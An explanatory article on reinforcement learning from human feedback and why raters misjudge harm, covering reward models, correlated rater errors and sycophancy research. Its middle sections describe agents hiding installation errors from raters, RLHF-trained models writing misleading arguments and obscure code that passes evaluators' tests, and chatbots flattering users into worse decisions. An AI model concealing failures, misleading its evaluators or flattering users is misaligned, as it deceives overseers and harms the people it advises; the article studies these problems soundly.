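# Training AI on human feedback when raters misjudge harm

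## How human ratings become a training signal

Training on human feedback adjusts an AI model using people's judgements of its replies. Developers first train a base model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate examples of good replies. It then writes its own replies, a scoring system assigns each one a reward, and an update makes high-reward replies more likely. When the rewards are based on people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

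RLHF is appealing because people can often recognise a good reply without being able to write down a rule for one. It therefore depends on raters, the people who compare or score replies, who may be paid annotators, experts or ordinary users. Raters sometimes make mistakes that other raters will not repeat. But they may also overlook a harm that most other raters miss too, or approve of a reply that works against the person who receives it, and training then rewards the model for the harm.

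### From a choice between two replies to a score

In a hypothetical case, a user tells a chatbot about a plan to put all their savings into a friend's venture. Reply A praises the plan. Reply B names the risks to the money and the friendship, and asks what the user would live on if the venture failed. In this case, B serves the user better, but 60% of raters choose A.

Each choice is recorded as a label for training. Labels can be comparisons like these, scores on a scale, or single clicks. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template for the field, people compared replies to about 33,000 prompts. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, instead used the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with a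 heart to 10%, and fitted a model that estimates how likely a reply is to earn a heart, given up to ten preceding turns of the conversation.

People cannot rate every reply that a model writes during training, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts raters' preferences and can score replies nobody has rated. (Anthropic's term is "preference model".) For comparisons, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

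P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The left side is the probability that a rater picks A over B. On the right, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two replies, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and it is σ(0) = 0.5 when they are equal.

To fit the scores, the developer computes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for every recorded choice and adjusts the reward model to minimize the average. This quantity is large when the rejected reply has the higher score. If the data contained only many ratings of the savings pair, the fit would settle where σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, which means r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reply A, which is assumed to be worse, would get the higher score even though the fitting worked correctly, because the reward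 model is trained to predict raters' choices and 60% of raters prefer A.

Often even the 40% is lost. According to *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), current practice is to train reward models on the majority label. The savings pair is then recorded as a win for A, exactly as if every rater had preferred A.

### From the score to the model's behaviour

The model under training is called a policy because, for each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible reply. Training shifts probability toward replies with high reward. Without a brake this can go badly wrong: Lambert mentions policies that repeat themselves, switch languages or produce nonsense. Most RLHF as of 2026 therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

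E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply the policy writes to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E is the average over prompts and replies, and the penalty is also averaged over prompts. The starting model is π_ref, and π(·|x) is the policy's probability distribution over replies to x. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's distribution has moved from the starting model's. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over replies that the new policy writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows when the new policy often writes things the starting model would hardly ever have written. The number β, which is greater than zero, sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

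This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each reply the probability

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) merely rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The penalty ties the policy to its starting point, and carries no information about whether A or B is the better advice. Since the formula divides the reward by β, a weak penalty can also turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour.

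The standard set-up does not account for a reply's later consequences. Lambert notes that it treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode, with a single reward for the whole reply. If the venture collapses a year later, the score of reply A does not change. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. It also misses later consequences when its comparisons come from raters who saw only the two replies.

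Developers rarely rely on one reward. Han and colleagues combined their heart model with two others fitted to annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (0.3), and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the hearts. They needed the safety reward because the heart model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, as users seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team left the bias in and relied on the safety reward to counteract it, which works only for harms that the safety annotators can recognize.

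Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) compiled an early catalogue of such problems in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorting them by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the policy. Two entries fit the savings case closely. Annotators' mistakes can be correlated, and a reward model fitted to approval allows a gap between what is good and what people rate as good. They also separated problems that better practice could solve within RLHF, such as raters' carelessness, from those that call for another method, such as raters' inability to judge difficult work.

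### Why raters differ

A split of 60 to 40 can come about in several ways, and the remedy depends on which of them produced it.

Tired raters sometimes mix up the two replies or hit the wrong button. Random errors like these differ from person to person and tend to cancel when a developer averages many ratings. Random clicking can shrink a clear preference for B toward an even split, but in a large pool it cannot produce a 60% majority for A.

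Errors that raters share can distort the training signal. Many raters may mistake warmth for helpfulness, or miss that "all my savings" means the user would have nothing left for rent. They err in the same direction on the same kind of item, and another hundred raters from the same pool would mostly make the same mistakes.

Raters with different values can disagree even when neither has overlooked anything. Two raters may both see that the user could lose everything, but one thinks backing a friend is worth the risk while the other puts security first. Their votes can still produce the wrong label for this user, because a rater who would happily take the gamble is judging for someone who might not.

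The figures below are invented, but they show how little the split itself reveals.

| Raters | Share of pool | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click without reading | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Miss the risk | 35% | 35% | 0% |
| See the risk, put loyalty first | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| See the risk, put security first | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Total | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Removing the careless raters raises A's share to 62.5%, so better quality control makes the wrong answer look more strongly supported. If the raters who missed the risk are told about it and all switch to B, A's share falls to 25%. The raters who put loyalty first don't change their choice in either case.

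Real ratings are messier than those in the table. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Someone who reads it as "supportive" might pick A every time while agreeing that B is the sounder advice. This rater would pass any test of consistency, and clearer instructions would fix the problem. The same researchers also found that inconsistency, which looks like random error, can skew ratings in a particular direction. In their analysis of two datasets of human ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators also changes whose values the ratings reflect, so these figures do not measure the effect of error alone. They are still a good reason not to assume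 that apparent noise will cancel out.

### What a rating can be wrong about

Calling the 60% mistaken requires a standard other than the vote. In the savings example, that standard is assumed. In practice, someone has to find one, and any standard they propose can be disputed.

Checkable facts are the firmest basis for judging a reply. We can check whether the friend's company exists or how often similar ventures fail, and a reply that gets these facts wrong is wrong no matter how many raters liked it. But reply A may contain no false statements, and its fault may be what it leaves out. Failure rates also do not settle how much risk is too much for this person. The eventual outcome is an unreliable guide too, because the venture may succeed and B may still have been the better advice given what anyone knew at the time.

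Another standard is the verdict the user would reach later, with fuller information. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, uses a similar standard. It defines an exchange as harming a user's standing in their own life to the extent that it leaves them with inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or actions that don't fit their values. The researchers chose these criteria because a failure on any of them can lead to actions the person later regrets, and they found users who had sent messages drafted by the AI and later disowned them. But regret can be a misleading measure of harm. People may condemn reasonable advice because they lost money or praise reckless advice because they made some, and the advice may have changed the values they now judge it by. Regret is also hard to observe.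 The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since a chat transcript seldom shows what the user values or did next.

Developers can also check ratings against a written policy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where the two conflicted. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Users who tried the update before release had liked it, but they had misjudged it by the standard of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

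But a company wrote the policy, and Han and colleagues start from the opposite complaint. They argue that annotators who follow guidelines express the researchers' idea of a good reply, which may not be what users want, so when clicks and guidelines disagree, the guidelines could be at fault. They do not claim that hearts measure true satisfaction. They found that a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of that user still being active in the second week. Hearts therefore predict return visits, but this measure also counts a user who comes back for more flattery as a success.

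The claim that raters share an error is safest when the standards for judging them agree, for example when a reply misstates the odds, the user would later have wanted a warning, and the policy forbids flattery. When the standards conflict, what looks like a mistake by raters may be a disagreement about values between them and whoever set the standard.

### The place of human ratings in 2026

Human ratings are now one of several training signals. In mathematics and programming, developers can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code, and reward the model automatically. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes these rewards as cheaper and less subjective than the alternatives, and finds the case for rubrics strongest where no outside check can settle the question, as with safety or the quality of an explanation. A rubric breaks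 quality into explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses each one, and the system combines the results into a reward. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this method depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

A language model can also replace the human rater in comparisons. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, uses a list of written principles to guide training. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) describes how developers can have a language model produce preference labels using such a list, then fit a preference model to those labels as usual.

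Sharma and colleagues write that human ratings still play a central role in post-training, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant signals wherever automatic checks are unavailable. Lambert describes how DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose recipe others have copied, finished its training on a mixture of automatically checked problems and preference reward models.

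AI companies have not disclosed how much weight the ratings carry in the leading models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's constitution as the aim of post-training and reports that crowd workers select preferred replies and evaluate safety. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, synthetic data and material from vendors and professionals, but has no separate entry for ratings.

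Ratings, or something derived from them, are hardest to avoid in cases like the advice about the savings, because no program can check that advice. A rubric could include the line "names the main risks", but only if its author, human or AI, had thought of the risks. Rubrics may also depend on raters' preferences. *JudgmentBench* cites work that trains rubric generators on preference data, or derives rubrics from pairwise comparisons during training. If 60% of raters like praise, that preference could become one of the criteria.

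## Why raters miss harm in replies they judge for others

A paid rater who compares the two replies about the savings has never met the user and has no money in the venture. The rater must work out, from text on a screen and perhaps in a few minutes, what the advice would do to a stranger. Sometimes the text leaves out the fact that would settle the matter, and sometimes it includes the fact but confident writing draws attention away from it. The rater may also misunderstand what the model can do, or may judge differently after a day spent on distressing material.

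### Harm outside the rater's view

The clearest cases involve AI agents, which run commands or use websites while people see only part of what happens. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The rater reads only a log. If the CUDA installation fails, the log normally shows an error message, but the agent can suppress the message by adding a few characters to its command.

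In the example, installing the driver adds 1 point, installing CUDA adds another 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. Hiding the failure subtracts another r points, where r is zero or more, because people may prefer to know about it. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater cannot tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Let p be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure.

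| What the agent did after installing the driver | True value | What the log contains about CUDA | Value the rater infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed CUDA | 11 | Success message | 11 |
| Stopped without trying | 1 | Nothing | 1 − p(5 + r) |
| Tried, failed and left the error visible | −4 | Error message | −4 |
| Tried, failed and hid the error | −4 − r | Nothing | 1 − p(5 + r) |

The value of a silent log is the weighted average of its values under the two explanations, p(−4 − r) + (1 − p) · 1, which simplifies to 1 − p(5 + r). A hidden failure looks better than a visible one when this value exceeds −4, that is, when p < 5/(5 + r).

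Suppose that r = 1 and the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%. The silent log then looks worth −0.2, well above the −4 of an honest error message, although the hidden failure is really worth −5. Lang and colleagues call this gap the overestimation error:

overestimation error = max(0, inferred value − true value)

Here it is 4.8 points. The rater will usually label the worse behaviour as better, and would reverse that preference only if more than 83% sure of concealment. The agent also loses nothing by discarding errors every time, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discards errors.

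This rater is attentive, wants the right things and reasons sensibly from the log, but makes the error because they don't know how the agent usually behaves. Lang and colleagues show that the error would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, though they call that case unrealistic.

Making raters more suspicious in general does not solve this problem. Suppose CUDA is so likely to fail that the agent should stop after installing the driver. A very suspicious rater marks the agent down for stopping, because the log looks the same as it would if the agent had hidden a failure. Training then favours trying to install CUDA anyway and showing the errors. In a second example, a successful installation prints nothing by default. A rater who distrusts missing output rewards the agent for producing a long log, even though the rater would rather not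 read it. In both examples the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification.

They also prove a general result for settings where a given state of the world always looks the same to the rater. If the ratings favour a policy that is not the best one, that policy must either make itself look better than it is or overjustify, relative to the best policy. The result also holds for direct preference optimisation, so dropping the reward model does not help. Their experiments used simulated raters, and in the CUDA example the agent switched behaviour exactly where the formula predicts. The work shows that missing information can lead a careful rater to give wrong labels, but it does not measure how often real raters face such logs or how suspicious they are.

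*The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a small study, found a related problem. A coding agent built a 3D scene with a house, trees and cars, while one person commented on the rendered picture without seeing the code. The agent failed in all ten runs at each of three levels of instruction. When the person pointed out missing trees, the agent changed the code and made objects overlap. When the person pointed out the overlap, the trees vanished again. Both faults came from the way the program checked for collisions with the ground, which was not visible in the picture. After the researchers added one instruction about that check, the agent succeeded within three rounds in each of three tests. The evaluator's comments were accurate but did not identify the cause. With one evaluator and one task, the study can only illustrate this problem.

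Raters also lack relevant facts about the user when they judge ordinary advice. The rater of the savings replies does not know whether the user has children, debts or another income, and the damage reply A could do depends on these facts. Giving raters more information can help, but only if they use it.

### Confident text and hidden errors

Raters often miss errors they could have found. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked paid online workers to look for faults in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hidden instructions about tone made some of the models' replies authoritative and persuasive, and others cautious and uncertain. The researchers then checked a subset of 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

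Workers marked factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive replies, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. The figures were 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious replies, and 4.3% and 20.3% for replies with no instruction about tone. The workers thought the assertive replies were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, the reverse of what the researchers found. The cautious replies tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors, but this does not explain why workers flagged more errors in them. The researchers admit that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, since they designed the experiment. That is a reason to distrust the exact percentages, but only a large bias could produce such a reversal.

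By contrast, the workers' estimates of factual errors hardly changed with the complexity of the language. The test left out fluency because nearly all the replies were fluent.

The study points to two wrong labels. The worker records "no factual error" for an assertive reply that contains one, and also tends to give that reply a better overall score. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, because good replies may simply sound more assertive. But in an earlier experiment in the same paper, factual errors lowered overall scores far less than refusals did. A rater who dislikes being refused will mark down a refusal immediately, but has to check a reply's claims to find a false one.

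First impressions may partly explain why raters miss harm. When Hosking and colleagues included replies that a model had written to a different prompt, workers rightly called them irrelevant but also rated them less factual, even though being off-topic does not make a statement false. The researchers suspect that workers formed a general opinion of a reply and let it influence their answers to specific questions.

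The models in that study date from 2023, but later work has found similar habits. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) had people evaluate several language models over three rounds, and reports that the evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can mask factual errors. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply the usual rule for judging summaries, which is that one sentence the source does not support makes the whole summary unfaithful. They had five AI judges score every sentence in four collections of summaries that already had human labels, then checked whether those labels matched the lowest sentence score or the average score more closely. The average was the better match for all five judges in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

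An annotator then checked a sample of summaries that people had passed as faithful but in which all five AI judges had flagged a sentence. Of the 78 flagged sentences, 61 contained real errors that people had missed. The sample is small and the AI judges chose which sentences to check, so it does not show how often people miss errors overall. Zhang and colleagues studied accuracy rather than safety, but harm can also be confined to a single sentence. If nine sentences about a medicine are sensible and the tenth gives a dangerous dose, a rater who goes by the general impression will approve the reply.

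### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training on human approval makes errors harder for people to catch. In their reading task, 35 evaluators each saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), too long to read in full in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

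The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer (a false approval) on questions the model got wrong both times. The last column gives the share of evaluators who made more mistakes overall when judging the trained model.

| Task | Source of the reward | False approvals before | False approvals after | Evaluators who got worse |
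|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

For programming, the researchers used an automatic reward instead of human ratings. They built it to imitate evaluators in a pilot, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Across the three set-ups, training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely improved.

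Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain the result. The trained reading model made up more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained coding model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs, so evaluators relied on their tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program failed almost three quarters of the full set of tests but passed every test its evaluator wrote.

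A later check casts doubt on how much ordinary RLHF contributed to this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and re-ran one of the two reading set-ups. They found that the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained saw passages cut so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of being right and could gain reward mainly by being persuasive.

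When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell. They did not see that pattern with the newer model and shortened passages either, although accuracy stayed close to chance. The original result therefore depended on the older model as well as the missing text. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators cannot check everything either. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll answered that the original paper never mentions this choice. They did not repeat the human study, re-run the programming task or dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

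The dispute is about why the models became misleading, not whether the evaluators made mistakes. Evaluators given three minutes and a long passage to read accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers even before the models were trained with reinforcement learning, and they accepted more when the arguments were better. This is good evidence about what raters miss under time pressure, but weak evidence that a well-built training process would produce such arguments. Because the study used only one time limit per task, it also doesn't show how much the limit contributed to the mistakes.

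### Mistaken beliefs about the model

A rater who sees everything and checks every fact can still choose badly because of a wrong assumption about what the model will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that can take a short route along the edge of a cliff or a long, safe one. A rater who watches the car complete the cliff route may prefer it, assuming the car will always drive this well. The trained car then takes the cliff route, and it may go over if it steers less precisely than the rater assumed.

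They describe the rater's choice with a formula like the one for reward models, but base the scores on how the rater expects the agent to act from then on. In a simplified version of their example, a safe action earns 0, while a risky action leads to a junction where the correct turn earns 10 and the wrong turn loses 10. If the agent takes the wrong turn 70% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 on average. A rater who thinks the agent goes wrong only 10% of the time values it at +8 and labels it the better choice.

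The researchers tested the idea on a simulated grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent made random moves at a set rate, and artificial raters assumed various rates. Raters with accurate beliefs produced the best agent at three of the four rates tested. When half of the moves were random, for example, raters who knew this produced an agent with an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who assumed perfect control. The exception was when a tenth of the moves were random. In that case, raters who wrongly assumed perfect control produced an agent that averaged 3.11, compared with 1.47 for raters who knew the true rate.

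They also ran an experiment in which people compared pairs of videos of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious video more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

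A short video can change raters' choices, so their beliefs influence the labels. The experiment does not show that raters normally expect too much of a model, or that the same thing happens with written replies. But a rater might, for example, approve an agent's plan to delete old files because they assume the agent will make a backup first.

### Strain, fatigue and exposure

Working conditions may also affect how raters judge. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged stress changes which replies people prefer, and that the change ends up in the trained model. They present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no new data.

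Studies and press reports support the start of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's argument by documenting psychological strain among content moderators and people who label dangerous material. These workers repeatedly see violence and abuse, have high daily quotas, and often lack secure contracts and mental health support. There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the strain could affect these raters too, because they may move between moderation and comparison tasks or because the comparisons may themselves involve self-harm, abuse and violence. Neither possibility has been measured.

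They also predict that strained raters will favour replies that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, and will care less about how soon a reply turns to practical help. This prediction draws on psychological research in which people treat their own mood as information about whatever they are judging. If this prediction is right, a rater could prefer a reply that only comforts a person in crisis over one that also directs the person to a doctor.

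Suppose a share f of the labels in a large pool comes from raters under strain, and strain changes the probability that they choose a particular reply by δ. The average then moves by f × δ. If 20% of labels come from strained raters and strain adds 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels from the same workforce makes the 53% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it back to 50%, even if the raters judge independently.

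Colleagues who judge alike also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If raters work in equal groups of n, and judgements within each group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent raters is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

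The most direct test would be to follow individual raters over time and check whether they prefer validating replies more strongly as they see more distressing material. If their preferences stayed stable after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. The companies that hold the records needed for this have not made them public.

### Which of these errors cancel out

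Errors are likely to be random when raters slip or misclick, or when they have no settled opinion and pick a reply to finish the task. The causes above can also produce random errors, but they produce shared errors when something pushes many raters in the same direction.

| Cause | More likely random if | More likely shared if |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Each rater overlooks a different part of a long record | The same part is hidden from everyone |
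| Confident or polished text | Raters have different tastes in style | Most raters take confidence as a sign of accuracy |
| Beliefs about the model | Raters' guesses scatter around the truth | Raters have seen the same demonstration or know the same reputation |
| Working conditions | Tired raters make occasional slips | Raters handle the same distressing material under the same pressure |

The theoretical case that raters make the same mistakes is strongest when they are missing information. Raters differ in how suspicious they are, but this may not stop them from making the same mistake. In the CUDA example with r = 1, a rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% and another who puts it at 70% both value the silent log above the honest error message, so their labels still tend to agree.

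The best direct evidence that raters make the same errors concerns persuasive text. Most evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues got worse at judging answers, so the result did not come from a few gullible people, though we can't tell from the figures how often the same answers fooled them. In the driving experiment, which concerned beliefs about the model, a group's choices shifted in a common direction, but only slightly.

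Working conditions are the hardest cause of error to classify as random or shared. A tired rater may click at random, which averaging can mostly remove. But a tired rater may also stop checking facts and judge by tone, and if colleagues do the same at the end of a long shift, fatigue becomes another source of the shared preference for confident replies. None of these studies measured which happens more often.

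## Why people approve of replies that work against their own interest

The user who asked about the savings knows the personal facts that a paid rater has to guess, so the user's rating should contain fewer errors caused by missing facts. But the user also hopes to hear that the plan is a good one, and usually rates the reply before anything has happened to the money.

### Pleasant now, costly later

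When a user rates a flattering reply, they have already enjoyed the praise, but the harm from acting on the reply may be a year away. Suppose, for illustration, that reading flattering reply A is worth 3 points to the user and acting on it will lose them 10, while reply B is worth 1 point and does no harm. If the user takes a share s of the later harm into account, A seems worth 3 − 10s, and the user prefers it to B whenever s is below 0.2. A user who foresees a tenth of the harm values A at 2 points and chooses it, although it will leave them 7 points worse off. A user can therefore report an experience honestly and still give the wrong label.

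People also enjoy approval for its own sake. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite research suggesting that people gain satisfaction from thinking well of themselves and from others thinking well of them. Flattery provides this satisfaction without requiring them to change, while honest advice often makes them feel worse and requires change. In Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), the psychologist Anat Perry gives the example of a friend who tells you that you did something wrong and need to apologise. Perry argues that people dislike hearing this, but that it is how they grow socially and morally.

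Some people never find out that a reply harmed them. A user who follows a chatbot's advice to wait for a friend to call first may lose the friendship and blame the friend, because nobody sees how the call would have gone. Flattery can also be hard to recognise. An article from Stanford (2026) describes a test question in which a user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model's reply never used the word "right". It called the behaviour unconventional and attributed it, in neutral, rather academic language, to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

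### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often AI models side with the user. They tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts: 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature. Another model sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated

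action endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + non-affirming replies)

Replies count only if they took an explicit position. For the typical model, that left 885 of the requests for advice and 1,432 of the harmful acts.

On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For ordinary advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points, since the researchers present it as the difference from 39%. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. They also sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit posts, although the forum had found every poster at fault. In one example described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's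 intention to clean up and blamed the park.

These figures depend on who the models are compared with. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepted the main findings but raised questions about method and interpretation. Cheng and colleagues agreed in their response that the right comparison depends on whether people want an adviser, an editor or an assistant. They had used the judgements of strangers with no stake in the matter, because users often regard AI as a neutral outsider. Close friends might judge differently. The figures also describe models from 2025, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models, though it has not disappeared.

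Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either defended the writer or agreed with the readers. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to take their side or not. The table shows how much the flattering replies changed people's answers, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

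| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of using the source again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

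After flattering replies, willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change one's own behaviour fell by 28%, 21% and 10% in relative terms, yet participants rated these replies 9–15% higher in quality. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

People trusted a reply less and rated it lower when it was presented as coming from an AI than when the same text was presented as human, but it influenced them just as much. A warm tone did not change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Flattery had a larger effect on people who saw its source as objective, and many participants described the flattering chatbot as "fair" or "honest". The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be why people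 felt less need to apologise.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the critical chatbot in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of being condemned, and some of the difference in willingness to apologise may come from the critical chatbot persuading people to do so. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

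The evidence is strong that people prefer the reply that makes them less willing to apologise, but weaker that an apology would have been in their interest, especially in the real conflicts. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict provides an outside check, but participants were judging somebody else's quarrel. The live chats were about participants' own quarrels, but no outsider had decided who was at fault, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous cases, so some of these participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

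*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in which 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them. They discussed it with a popular chatbot in its default form, one that validated their views or one that challenged them. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer answers and developed their thoughts further.

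The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, which suggests that the flattering condition in such experiments is close to what users ordinarily get. But Hall and Hart studied one conversation on one subject, and feeling that one has learned something is different from making a better decision.

### What Claude's users approved of

Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale, which is a fairly lenient standard.

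| Potential to distort | What a severe case looks like | Frequency of severe cases | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

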